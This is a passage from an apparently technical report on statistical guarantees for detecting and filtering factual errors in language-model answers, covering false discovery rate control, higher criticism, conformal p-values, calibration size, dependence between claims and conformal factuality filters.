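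The guarantee limits the average share of flags that are wrong, and the average includes answers without flags, which count as zero. Suppose that a company checks 1,000 reports at α = 5%. 900 are flawless, and the other 100 each contain one blatant error that the procedure always flags. About 45 of the flawless reports get flagged, and every flag in them is wrong. In the 100 flawed reports, the share of flags that are wrong averages about 5%. The average over all 1,000 reports is (45 + 5)/1,000 = 5%, which meets the guarantee. But employees open only the 145 reports that have flags, and in those the average is 50/145, or 34%.

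Limiting the average share of wrong flags to α also gives a weak guarantee about single answers. The chance that at least a share γ of an answer's flags are wrong cannot exceed α/γ, so at α = 5%, at most one answer in ten has half or more of its flags wrong. Other methods directly address the particular set of flags selected. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the actual share of wrong flags in a selection, for p-values computed by comparison with labelled examples.

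### The same procedure as an any-error alarm

Benjamini-Hochberg flags at least one claim exactly when some p(i), the i-th smallest of the n p-values, is at most iα/n. *An improved Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance* (Simes, 1986) had already used this condition to test a whole set of hypotheses at once. In fact-checking, Simes's test rejects the assumption that all the claims are true whenever this condition holds. If the tests are independent, its false alarm rate is exactly α.

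So one calculation produces both a verdict on the whole response and a list of suspect claims, and the verdict's false alarm rate is the same at every response length. The next table compares the uncorrected checker from the start of this section with the same checker after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%. The last two rows are for responses with one false claim.

| | Uncorrected, 100 claims | Corrected, 100 claims | Uncorrected, 1,000 claims | Corrected, 1,000 claims |
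|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if all claims are true | 87% | 5% | over 99.9% | 5% |
| Chance of flagging the false claim | 90% | 53% | 90% | 30% |
| Average number of wrong flags | 2 | under 0.1 | 20 | under 0.1 |

The correction almost eliminates wrong flags, but the checker now misses the error about half the time in the shorter answer and 70% of the time in the longer one. Like the worst-claim score, Benjamini-Hochberg loses power as the answer gets longer if the answer still contains only one error.

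*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses a version of the procedure only to detect whether a response contains a hallucination. It computes several suspicion scores for the response, turns each into a p-value, and flags the response if the p-values pass the ranked cutoffs. The tests are different scores for the same response instead of different claims, but the purpose is again to keep the false alarm rate below α regardless of the number of tests.

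### Detecting errors before locating them

There can be good evidence that an answer contains errors even when no particular claim looks suspicious enough to name. In the higher criticism example, the eight small p-values ran from 0.002 to 0.012, in an answer with 100 claims. Higher criticism raised an alarm at a false alarm rate of 5%, but Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% flags nothing. All eight p-values are above its cutoffs, which rise from 0.0005 for the smallest to 0.004 for the eighth.

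At α = 15%, the eighth cutoff rises to 0.012 and the procedure flags all eight claims. Chance would account for about 1.2 of them. This is a good list for a reader willing to look up eight claims, but the guarantee holds only if the reader chooses α before seeing the p-values, rather than raising it until something gets flagged.

Hemerik gives an example with 4,088 p-values from data on riboflavin production. A method that keeps the chance of any wrong rejection below 5% identified 54 individual hypotheses as false. A related calculation on the same p-values showed, with 95% confidence, that at least 104 of the hypotheses were false, including at least 90 of the 100 with the smallest p-values.

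In the theory of long answers, a cutoff of √(2q log n) flags about n^(1−q) true claims, while the whole answer contains about n^(1−β) false claims, so most flags are wrong unless q is at least β. A false claim has a good chance of passing this cutoff only if r is at least q. Locating a useful share of the false claims while keeping most flags right therefore requires r above β, which is stricter than the detection boundary. Donoho and Jin accordingly divided the detectable cases into two groups, and the individual signals can be estimated only in the easier group.

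Abraham, Castillo and Roquain (2021), in *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences*, calculated how small any method can make the total error near this limit, where total error is the false discovery rate plus the expected share of false claims missed. With s false claims among n, the critical separation is √(2 log(n/s)), which is the same as r = β. If μ exceeds this value by b, the smallest possible worst-case total error approaches 1 − Φ(b) as n and s grow and false claims become rarer. At the critical value, it is 50%, almost all of it from missed false claims. It is 16% one standard deviation above the critical value and 84% one standard deviation below.

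For an answer with 1,000 claims, the two limits compare as follows.

| False claims in 1,000 | μ needed to detect that there are errors | μ needed to locate about half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | near 0 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The gap between detecting that a text contains errors and locating them is widest when there are many faint errors. It closes when only one claim is false, because all the evidence of an error then comes from that claim, and a check strong enough to detect the error usually also locates it.

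As before, the limits for infinitely long answers overstate performance on real ones. With 32 false claims in 1,000 and μ = 2.6, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% flags only about a quarter of the false claims. A test using the plain average of the scores would flag the answer as a whole roughly 85% of the time.

Abraham and colleagues also proved that, in the limit, accepting a larger share of wrong flags barely reduces the share of false claims that are missed. It does help at realistic lengths. For 100 claims, raising α from 5% to 15% lowers the strictest cutoff from a score of 3.29 to 2.97, which raises the chance that a lone false claim with μ = 3 passes it from 39% to 51%.

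### Two meanings of "false discovery rate"

In the statistics above, a "discovery" is a flagged claim, and a false discovery is a true claim that got flagged. Some work on language models uses the term for nearly the opposite. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) filtered answers to medical questions by deleting every claim whose confidence score fell below a threshold. They use "discovery" for a claim that was kept, so their false discovery rate is the fraction of kept claims that are false, which are errors the reader will see. A clearer name for this rate is the false share of kept claims.

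The two senses of "false discovery rate" can give very different numbers. If the uncorrected checker examines 1,000 claims, 10 of which are false, it flags on average 9 false claims and 19.8 true ones, so about 69% of its flags are wrong. Deleting all the flagged claims leaves about 971, one of which is false, so about 0.1% of the kept claims are false.

A low false share of kept claims is also easy to achieve when errors are rare. Only 1% of the claims in this answer were false to begin with, so a checker that deletes nothing meets a 5% target. Some statisticians use a similar measure, dividing the number of missed signals by the number of items that pass the test. Abraham and colleagues consider this a poor measure when signals are rare and divide by the number of signals instead. In the example, the one missed claim is 0.1% of the kept claims but 10% of the false ones. A filter that guarantees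 a low false share of kept claims may therefore still miss a large share of the false claims.

### When limiting wrong flags is the wrong goal

A low false discovery rate is a poor target for the medicine report, because a missed tenfold overdose could kill a patient, while a wrong flag takes someone a few minutes to check in a reference book.

This comparison assumes that a look-up always settles whether a claim is true. In a 1,000-claim report with one false claim, the uncorrected checker requires about 21 look-ups and misses the error 10% of the time. The corrected checker requires fewer than one look-up on average but misses the error 70% of the time. The uncorrected checker is the better choice if missing an error is worse than doing about 34 look-ups. For a 100-claim report, that threshold is about six look-ups. If missing an error in the 1,000-claim report is worse than doing about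 9,800 look-ups, looking up every claim without using the checker is better still.

If missing an error is as bad as doing 500 look-ups, the best cutoff for this checker flags about 31 of the 1,000 claims and catches the false one 93% of the time. About 97% of its flags are wrong, far above the 5% limit that statisticians often choose by habit. But Benjamini-Hochberg doesn't require a low α. *Asymptotic Bayes-optimality under sparsity of some multiple testing procedures* (2010) proves that, as errors become rare and the number of tests grows, the procedure reaches the lowest possible expected loss if α is chosen to fit how bad each of the two kinds of mistake is. This holds even when the expected number of errors stays fixed as the number of tests grows.

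*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, uses the share of errors caught as its main measure because real hallucinations are rare, and uses false positives to measure how much screening people must do. A detector trained for the task caught all 20 hallucinations in a set of authentic reviews, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. The general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, caught 85% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. If these rates held for an answer with 100 claims and one error, the trained detector would flag about 23 claims and Claude about one. The trained detector would be worth the extra work only if missing an error were worse than doing about 145 extra look-ups. This assumes the trained detector catches every error, which 20 cases can't establish, because a detector that catches 86% of hallucinations would find all 20 about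 5% of the time. *HalluPeer* suggests leaving the final decision on flagged items to a person or a stronger model, which would reduce the harm from wrong flags.

A low false discovery rate matters more when nobody will check the flags, for example if software deletes or rewrites every flagged claim, or when the flags are the published result. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one AI model searches for patterns in another's behavior, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. Without correction, 40% to 95% of the patterns these systems reported were false. A variant of Benjamini-Hochberg that allows any dependence between tests reduced this to around the 10% target, but the systems then found 36% fewer real patterns on average. Part of that loss may have occurred because the experiment reserved half of its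 query budget for testing patterns instead of searching for them.

Even where a low rate of wrong flags is the right goal, that rate covers all flags together and can be much higher among the ones that matter most. If a checker produced 95 correct flags on dates and five wrong flags on doses, only 5% of its flags would be wrong overall, but every flag on a dose would be wrong.

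## Turning checker scores into valid p-values

The tests in the last two sections start from p-values, but fact-checkers produce scores, such as a confidence of 0.8, or verdicts, such as "not supported". In the examples, the scores of true claims followed a known bell curve, so each score had an exact p-value. Nobody knows the curve for a real checker, so people have to estimate it from claims they have already checked.

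### The conformal p-value

The usual way to do this is conformal calibration. Someone collects m claims that people have confirmed to be true and runs the checker on them. A new claim then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration claims at least as suspicious as the new one) / (m + 1).

Suppose 11 of 999 calibration claims look at least as suspicious as the dose in the medicine report. The dose then has a p-value of 12/1,000, or 0.012.

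This works because, if the new claim is true and comes from the same source as the calibration claims, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000. Its chance of being among the 12 most suspicious is therefore 1.2%, whatever the curve looks like. Even a useless checker produces valid p-values this way, although they will rarely be small for false claims.

### How many calibration claims a long answer needs

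The p-value can never be smaller than 1/(m + 1), even for an absurd claim. The Bonferroni test on n claims needs a p-value of at most α/n, so it can raise an alarm only if

m ≥ n/α − 1.

At α = 5%, an answer with 100 claims requires at least 1,999 true calibration claims, and an answer with 500 claims requires at least 9,999.

Other tests can work with fewer calibration examples, but only if several claims look bad at once. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) points out that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure must flag at least n/(α(m + 1)) claims or none at all. For an answer with 100 claims, the table shows how many must have the smallest possible p-value to trigger this procedure or higher criticism at its threshold of 4.8.

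| Calibration claims | Smallest p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | impossible | 20 | 6 |
| 499 | 0.002 | impossible | 4 | 3 |
| 999 | 0.001 | impossible | 2 | 2 |
| 1,999 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,499 | 0.0004 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three methods, higher criticism performs best with a small calibration set when an answer has several errors, but it needs the largest set when the answer has only one.

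With the minimum of 1,999 calibration claims, the test flags the wrong dose only if it looks more suspicious than all of them. With μ = 3 this happens about 34% of the time, compared with 39% if the curve were known. If one glaringly false claim in the calibration set is mislabelled as "true", any less suspicious claim has a p-value of at least 0.001, and the Bonferroni test can't flag it.

The false alarm rate also depends on which calibration claims a company happens to collect. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets. By the formula they use, one in ten companies with 1,999 calibration claims would get false alarms on more than about 11% of flawless 100-claim answers, instead of 5%. With 19,999 calibration claims, that figure falls to about 7%. Bates and colleagues also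 offer adjusted p-values that keep the false alarm rate within the intended limit for at least 90% of companies. With 1,000 calibration claims, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, so a Bonferroni alarm over 100 claims would require about 9,200 calibration claims.

Deng and Fu conclude that randomization is not generally a substitute for more calibration data. With 199 calibration claims, the smallest possible p-value without randomization is 0.005. A program can replace that value with a random number between 0 and 0.005. Deng and Fu prove that this is valid if each claim gets its own independent draw, and that Benjamini-Hochberg keeps its guarantee. But even the most suspicious possible claim would draw a number below 0.0005 only 10% of the time.

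### Why yes-or-no verdicts waste the method

Many checkers return only "supported" or "not supported". Suppose such a checker wrongly rejects 39 of 1,999 true calibration claims. Every claim it rejects in a new answer then has a p-value of 40/2,000 = 0.02, and every claim it accepts has a p-value of 1. A larger calibration set would still give only two possible p-values. With these p-values, the Bonferroni test over 100 claims can never raise an alarm.

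Higher criticism also has only one cutoff to try. With k flagged claims among 100, its value is (k − 2)/1.4, which compares the number of flags with the two expected by chance. Five or more flags appear by chance in 5.1% of flawless answers, so a false alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least six flags. If the checker catches 90% of false claims, an answer with one error gets at least six flags less than 5% of the time.

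The full scores behind the same verdicts would do much better, because the verdicts discard the difference between a claim that barely failed and one that the evidence flatly contradicts. With a known curve and this checker's separation of about 3.3, the strictest cutoff for 100 claims catches the lone error 52% of the time.

A program can build graded scores from yes-or-no answers. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), for example, averages yes-or-no judgements on whether each of several fresh answers supports a fact. Ten fresh answers give eleven possible scores, which is better than two, but a Bonferroni test over 100 claims can still raise an alarm only if at most about one true claim in 2,000 gets the worst score. Fine distinctions among the most suspicious claims matter most. A score that gives the worst 1% of claims the same value is no use for finding a single error, even if it spreads out the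 claims in the middle.

### When claims look suspicious together

A checker may judge ten claims about side effects against the same web page. If the search engine returned a page about a different medicine with a similar name, all ten can look false even though they are true. Claims can also be about the same poorly documented topic, or depend on an earlier mistake in the answer.

Suppose an answer has 100 claims, all true, in ten groups of ten. The claims in each group rely on the same page and always have the same p-value, while different groups are independent. Each p-value is valid by itself, but tests that should have a false alarm rate of 5% now behave very differently.

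| Test | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.5% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 5% |
| Higher criticism | at least 22% |

Higher criticism raises an alarm whenever a group's p-value is 0.025 or lower. The group's ten claims then all fall at or below a cutoff where we would expect 2.5 claims by chance, which would be an excess of 4.8 standard deviations if claims were independent. With ten groups, this false alarm occurs in 22% of answers with no false claims.

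Weaker dependence also increases the variance of the number of flags. If the flags on any two true claims have correlation ρ, the variance for n true claims is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. For 100 claims and a correlation of only 0.03, this factor is nearly 4, so the true standard deviation is about twice what the higher criticism formula assumes.

Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, found that short-range dependence between values has no first-order effect on higher criticism. Under strong dependence, higher criticism behaves as if only one value from each very large block were left, and methods based on the largest value can beat it. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) extends the theory for weakly dependent data, provided that the search covers only small p-values. *Innovated higher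 criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009), also by Hall and Jin, proposes a version for correlated noise that transforms the data before testing. A fact-checker using this version would need a good estimate of which claims tend to look suspicious together. The dependence in a report also isn't always short-range, because claims twenty paragraphs apart may rely on the same page.

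A more practical solution is to set the higher criticism threshold using whole answers that contain no errors, because their scores already include the usual dependence between claims. By the same rank argument as for single claims, a 5% false alarm rate requires at least 19 flawless answers, and a stable threshold requires many more. But if errors are independent and 1% of claims are false, hardly any 500-claim answers are flawless, so people would have to correct almost all of them before using them to set the threshold.

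Benjamini-Hochberg is safer because it remains valid when p-values are positively dependent. Roughly, this means that if one true claim has a higher p-value, the other claims are at least as likely to have higher ones. Under the formal version of this condition, the false discovery rate stays at or below α times the share of claims that are true. Wrong flags may still cluster. In the example with ten groups, 95% of flawless answers get no flags and the other 5% get at least ten.

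Sharing evidence will often create positive dependence, but nothing guarantees it. If a checker has a language model rank the claims in an answer against each other, one claim can look worse only if another looks better. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction covers every kind of dependence. It divides α by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about 5.2 for 100 claims and 6.8 for 500. A 5% target for 100 claims becomes about 1%. The strictest cutoff rises from a score of 3.29 to 3.73, and the chance that a lone false claim with μ = 3 passes it falls from 39% to 23%. The number of calibration claims needed to flag a lone error rises from 1,999 to about 10,400.

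For detecting a single error, the corrected procedure is worse than the Bonferroni test, which is also valid under any dependence and keeps the cutoff at 3.29. With 100 claims, the corrected procedure has a looser cutoff than Bonferroni only if it flags at least six.

### Sharing one calibration set

Conformal p-values also depend on one another because they are all computed from the same calibration set. If the calibration claims happen to look unusually trustworthy, every new claim looks more suspicious. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this dependence is positive, so Benjamini-Hochberg keeps its average guarantee as long as the claims have no other harmful dependence.

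Giving each claim its own calibration set would avoid the problem, but dividing 2,000 calibration claims among 100 tests leaves 20 for each, so no p-value could be below 0.047. Biscio, Mazoyer and Vejling (2025) compared the two approaches on spatial data in *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control*. With the same number of simulated samples, one shared set gave substantially more power than separate sets.

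Tests that combine evidence from all the claims are less robust. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between two true claims' p-values is only 1/(m + 2), but these small correlations add up. Fisher's test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values, has a false alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many new claims as calibration claims. For one 100-claim answer and 1,999 calibration claims, the same formula gives only about 5.4%. The problem becomes serious if someone pools 60 such answers to test whether a model makes any errors at all.

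*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* uses simulations of the exact joint distribution of conformal p-values. The same simulations could supply a threshold for higher criticism that accounts for the dependence between p-values computed from the same calibration set, but not for the dependence between claims that rely on the same web page.

### Calibration claims from another domain

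The rank argument fails if the calibration claims don't resemble the new ones. Suppose a company calibrates its checker on medical claims and then uses it on local history, where searches find less evidence and true claims score half a standard deviation higher. The Bonferroni cutoff of 3.29 then produces a false alarm on 23% of 100-claim answers that contain no false claims, rather than 5%. If true and false claims in the new domain both score half a standard deviation lower instead, the chance of catching a single false claim with μ = 3 falls from 39% to about 21%.

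*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) provides some evidence of how large such differences can be. It tests conformal p-values on the numerical claims, such as demand forecasts and voltage estimates, that AI agents exchange while running a simulated power grid. With one calibration set for all six types of claim, the overall false alarm rate was exactly the intended 5%, but the rates for individual types ranged from 0.6% to 26%. With separate calibration for each type, the range narrowed to between 4.8% and 7.7%. A fact-checker could likewise calibrate dates, doses and quotations separately, but each type would then need its own 1,999 claims.

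In the experiment, false claims also raised the false alarm rate among the true claims alongside them, a problem that more calibration data would not solve. At a nominal 5%, the false alarm rate was 5.07% without injected errors and 16.7% among true claims that appeared alongside a false one. The checker compares claims with each other, so a false claim can make its true neighbors look inconsistent. At a target of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg had a false discovery rate of 10.7% without injected errors and 46.8% with them.

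Something similar could happen in text if a checker uses neighboring sentences as context. If a report wrongly says that a medicine is a beta blocker, a true statement about how the medicine works may look false. This doesn't affect the any-error verdict's false alarm rate, which concerns only answers without errors, but it makes the list of suspect claims unreliable when an answer contains an error.

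If the new domain contains the same kinds of claims in different proportions, one can give more weight to the kinds of calibration claims that are common in the new text. *Almost Controlled* (2026) analyzes Benjamini-Hochberg with p-values weighted this way, assuming that the weights are known and don't vary too much. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with an unknown mixture of question types. It calibrates on hallucinated answers instead of correct ones, so it can aim to catch a minimum share of hallucinations, which is closer to what a reader of the medicine report wants. But it handles short answers, and it needs a collection of past errors that resemble future ones.

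### False claims that never reach the checker

Even perfect p-values don't help if the false claim disappears when a program splits the answer into claims. Suppose the medicine report says that patients with kidney disease can take up to 40 mg a day, when 40 mg is the limit only for people with healthy kidneys. If the extracted claim is "The maximum dose is 40 mg a day", it no longer mentions kidney disease and looks true. A true claim can also lose a condition and cause a false alarm.

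If a share e of false claims is extracted and still false, a checker that catches a share w of those catches only e × w of all false claims. When e is 85%, the Bonferroni test's 39% chance of catching the wrong dose falls to 33%, and even a flawless checker would miss 15% of errors.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, measured how often extraction goes wrong. Four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE's extractor had taken from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete facts had lost a condition, and 38% referred ambiguously to a person or thing. The extractor also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer, compared with 24.5 that it extracted. The annotators counted a fact as missed only if it linked statements, such as by saying that one event caused another or happened before it. If a report wrongly says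 that a medicine works because it slows the heart, the extractor may list two true facts, that the medicine works and that it slows the heart, and omit the false causal claim.

Liu and colleagues didn't measure these rates separately for false claims. If the rates are the same for false claims, about 5% of them would be missing and another 12% or so would be incomplete. An incomplete false claim may still be false, so the best possible power would be between 83% and 95%.

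Their own system uses three language models to look for incomplete and missing facts, then repairs them. It had 19.2% fewer incomplete facts than the best alternative, and its repair step reduced missing facts by 37%. These gains are useful, but most of the incomplete and missing facts remain.

### Trials on text

Trials that apply higher criticism directly to a fact-checker's claim scores are hard to find. The closest ones apply the same statistics to other questions about text.

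Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, tried to detect whether a person had edited an article written by a language model. This is similar to finding false claims, because a few human sentences are hidden among many machine-written ones. They scored each sentence by how predictable its words were to a second language model, since AI-written sentences tend to be more predictable. They turned each score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of AI-written sentences of the same length, then used a version of higher criticism to combine the p-values.

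In simulated tests, the method had some power when humans had written only 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article. On longer articles, averaging about 180 sentences, it was more accurate than using the smallest p-value alone or training a classifier on the whole text.

Kashtan and Kipnis also had an editor change 18 AI-written biographies of 51 to 80 sentences. With the language model Phi-2 as the scorer and a 5% false alarm rate, higher criticism detected 12 of the 18 edited versions but raised an alarm on three of the 18 originals. With GPT-2, it detected six and raised no false alarms. A 5% rate would usually produce fewer than three false alarms in 18 documents, and dependence between sentences is one possible reason for the excess. In practice, Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting the threshold on complete unedited documents where possible.

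The Bonferroni test didn't detect any of the edited biographies. This is weak evidence against the test, because most sentence lengths had only about 100 calibration sentences. The smallest possible p-value for those lengths was therefore about 0.01, while a 60-sentence article requires one below 0.0009. The edits also affected 10% to 29% of the sentences, a much larger share than the errors in the medicine report. For 60 sentences, averaging the scores becomes competitive with higher criticism when about 13% of the sentences are edited, so averaging might have worked just as well for most of these biographies. Kashtan and Kipnis mention Fisher's test as an alternative for heavily edited text but don't report results for it.

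Research on watermarks has compared higher criticism with a test that adds up the signals. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words that a detector with the right key can recognize. If users edit the text, only some of the words still carry the pattern. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, studied texts with n words or word fragments in which a share n^(−a) carries a signal of strength n^(−b). They proved that detection is possible in very long texts if a + 2b is below 1, and that higher criticism achieves this without knowing a or b. Adding up the signals works only if a + b is below 1/2. With a = b = 0.3, for example, higher criticism succeeds when the text is long enough, but the sum fails.

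In their simulations and language-model experiments, however, the sum was more robust, especially on short texts. Here again, a test that is best in the limit does worse at realistic lengths. This result doesn't make the sum a good choice for detecting a lone factual error, because a watermark leaves many faint signals even after some editing.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* is closer to fact-checking because it combines several scores for one response. Its four scores measure how much 20 sampled answers to the same short question differ. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested four language models on two sets of questions, with 1,000 calibration prompts and a false alarm rate of 10%. On the trivia questions, the combination detected 82% to 91% of hallucination-prone prompts and beat each individual score for three of the four models. On questions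 about a given passage, it detected 57% to 71% and was never the best. Its main advantage was consistency. For example, the score based on shared wording was the best individual score for two models on the passage questions, but it detected only 30% to 57% on trivia.

The researchers then mixed calibration prompts from both sets of questions and increased the total to 3,000. Power changed by less than four percentage points in every case and usually rose a little. This doesn't show that calibration from another domain is harmless, because the mixture still included prompts from the domain under test. The written algorithm includes the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, but in the experiments they adjusted the threshold until the false alarm rate was 10%. So the power figures don't show whether the p-values would have kept false alarms at that level without the adjustment. They always used four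 tests, so the results also don't show how power changes as an answer gets longer.

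## Guarantees obtained by deleting doubtful claims

A program can delete every doubtful claim instead of flagging it for the reader to look up. This helps only if the remaining text is reliable. Conformal calibration, the method used above to turn scores into p-values, can also guarantee that reliability to some extent.

### Conformal factuality

The standard method, conformal factuality, comes from Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). It has five steps.

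1. Collect n answers to typical prompts, split them into claims, and label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example by sampling five more answers and counting how many of them contain the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest cutoff at which every kept claim is true.
4. Sort these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
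5. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff, and have a language model join the others into a text.

Suppose a calibration answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and the third and fifth are false. Its cutoff must be just above 0.80 to remove both false claims, but this also removes the true claim at 0.70.

With 19 calibration answers and α = 10%, step 4 picks the 18th cutoff. A new answer also has a lowest safe cutoff, which nobody knows, and it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. With a probability of 90% it is among the lowest 18, and then the filter removes every false claim. So the guarantee is

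P(the filtered answer contains any false claim) ≤ α.

This probability is an average over prompts and possible calibration sets, and the new answer must come from the same source as the calibration answers. Claims within an answer may depend on each other in any way, because the method ranks whole answers. At α = 10%, it can work with as few as nine calibration answers, however long they are, although longer answers take more work to label.

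The guarantee limits how often the final text contains a false claim. It doesn't ensure that the filter can detect false claims, because answers that had none to begin with also count as successes. If 1% of claims are false, at most 10% of ten-claim answers contain a false claim, so a filter that deletes nothing already meets a 10% target.

Unlike flagging, rebuilding the text from the kept claims also removes any false claim that the splitting step missed, as long as the language model adds nothing when it joins the claims.

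Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and did the labelling themselves. In biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method deleted around half of the claims. On search-engine questions and maths problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points from around 75%. The method deleted about a quarter of the claims in answers to the questions and a tenth in answers to the maths problems.

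### How many true claims the filter deletes in longer answers

The cutoff has to be above the most convincing false claim in an answer, and an answer with more false claims is likelier to contain a very convincing one. If an answer has s false claims, and each independently gets past the filter with probability q, the guarantee requires

1 − (1 − q)ˢ ≤ α.

At α = 10%, q can be 10% with one false claim but only about 1% with ten. The table shows the resulting loss of true claims if confidence scores follow bell curves and true claims score, on average, μ standard deviations higher than false ones.

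| False claims per answer | Highest allowed q | True claims kept, μ = 2 | True claims kept, μ = 3 | μ needed to keep 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 76% | 96% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.05% | 38% | 76% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.105% | 14% | 47% | 3.8 |

At a constant error rate of 1% and μ = 2, the filter can keep everything in a ten-claim answer. It keeps 77% of the true claims in an answer with 100 claims, 49% with 500 and 38% with 1,000. An answer with 100 claims has one false claim on average, and the filter deletes 89% of such false claims but also about 22 true claims per answer.

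These figures assume a separate cutoff for each length. With a single cutoff for all answers, long ones fail more often than the guaranteed average rate. Suppose half of a company's answers have one false claim and the other half have ten. An average failure rate of 10% then allows a q of about 2%. After filtering, about 2% of the short answers still contain a false claim, compared with 18% of the long ones. If the company had calibrated to a 10% failure rate on the short answers alone, 65% of the long ones would still contain a false claim.

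### Limiting the false share of kept claims

Prinster and colleagues avoid this problem with a looser target, a limit on the expected share of kept claims that are false. At a fixed error rate, the same cutoff leaves about the same share of false claims in an answer of any length, so the filter doesn't have to get stricter for longer answers. But the number of false claims left grows with length. The next table compares the two targets when 10% of claims are false and μ = 2.

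| Claims | True claims kept, at most 10% of answers with any false claim | False claims left | True claims kept, false share of 5% | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 0.1 | 97% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 38% | 0.1 | 97% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.1 | 97% | 46 |

Neither target is good for a long medical report, because meeting the first requires deleting most of the report and meeting the second leaves dozens of errors, any of which could be a wrong dose.

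The guarantee can be relaxed to allow some false claims. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, object that conformal factuality treats any number of false claims as the same failure, and suggest letting users set their own tolerance. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, allow up to three false claims in some of their experiments on biographies, because their scores weren't good enough to remove every false claim without deleting too much. Mohri and Hashimoto also derived a version that requires only a chosen fraction of the kept claims to be true, but found little benefit.

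### Why the false share needs a different proof

Conformal factuality is a special case of conformal risk control, which limits the expected value of a loss. In this case, the loss is 1 if any kept claim is false and 0 otherwise. The procedure adds an imaginary answer with the worst possible loss to the calibration set, then chooses the lowest cutoff at which the average loss is at most α.

The usual proof compares this cutoff with an ideal one, which we could choose if we also knew the new answer's loss. The ideal cutoff keeps the average loss over all n + 1 answers at or below α. The new answer is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. The real cutoff is at least as strict as the ideal one, because we calculate it as if the new answer had the largest possible loss. If a stricter cutoff can never increase the loss, the expected loss at the real cutoff is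 also at most α.

This last step fails for the false share. If one of ten kept claims is false, the false share is 10%. If a stricter cutoff deletes five true claims, the share rises to 20%. If only the false claim is left, the share is 100%, and deleting that claim reduces it to zero.

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) shows that the ordinary procedure can fail arbitrarily badly on non-monotonic losses. His proof relies instead on stability: if adding the new answer to the calibration set would change the average loss only slightly, the expected loss can exceed α only slightly. For any loss between 0 and 1, he bounds the excess by a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration answers. With 101 possible cutoffs and 1,000 calibration answers, the bound is 7.5 percentage points, so a 5% target guarantees only 12.5%. With 100,000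 answers, the excess is at most 0.8 points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also shows that approximate control requires many calibration examples relative to the number of possible cutoffs, and proves a matching lower bound.

Prinster and colleagues change the procedure as well. They start from the strictest cutoff and loosen it only as long as the calibration answers meet the target, so every stricter cutoff meets it too. They prove that the expected loss is at most

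α + Kε,

where K is how fast the loss can change as the cutoff moves, and ε limits how far the chosen cutoff moves, on average, when one calibration answer replaces another. An answer's false share actually jumps whenever the cutoff passes a claim, so the smoothness that K requires is an idealization.

In an experiment on MedLFQA, a collection of medical questions with answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the filter held the average false share over 25 random splits of the data at or below the target at every level tested. It also kept at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often many more.

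### A guarantee that holds only on average

Length is one of several reasons a filter can be safe on average but unsafe for a particular kind of answer. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, using eight topics and 300 answers per topic from each model. They aimed for 80% of filtered answers to contain no false claim. With one cutoff for all topics, Gemma-3 12B reached 88% on films but only 65% on artworks.

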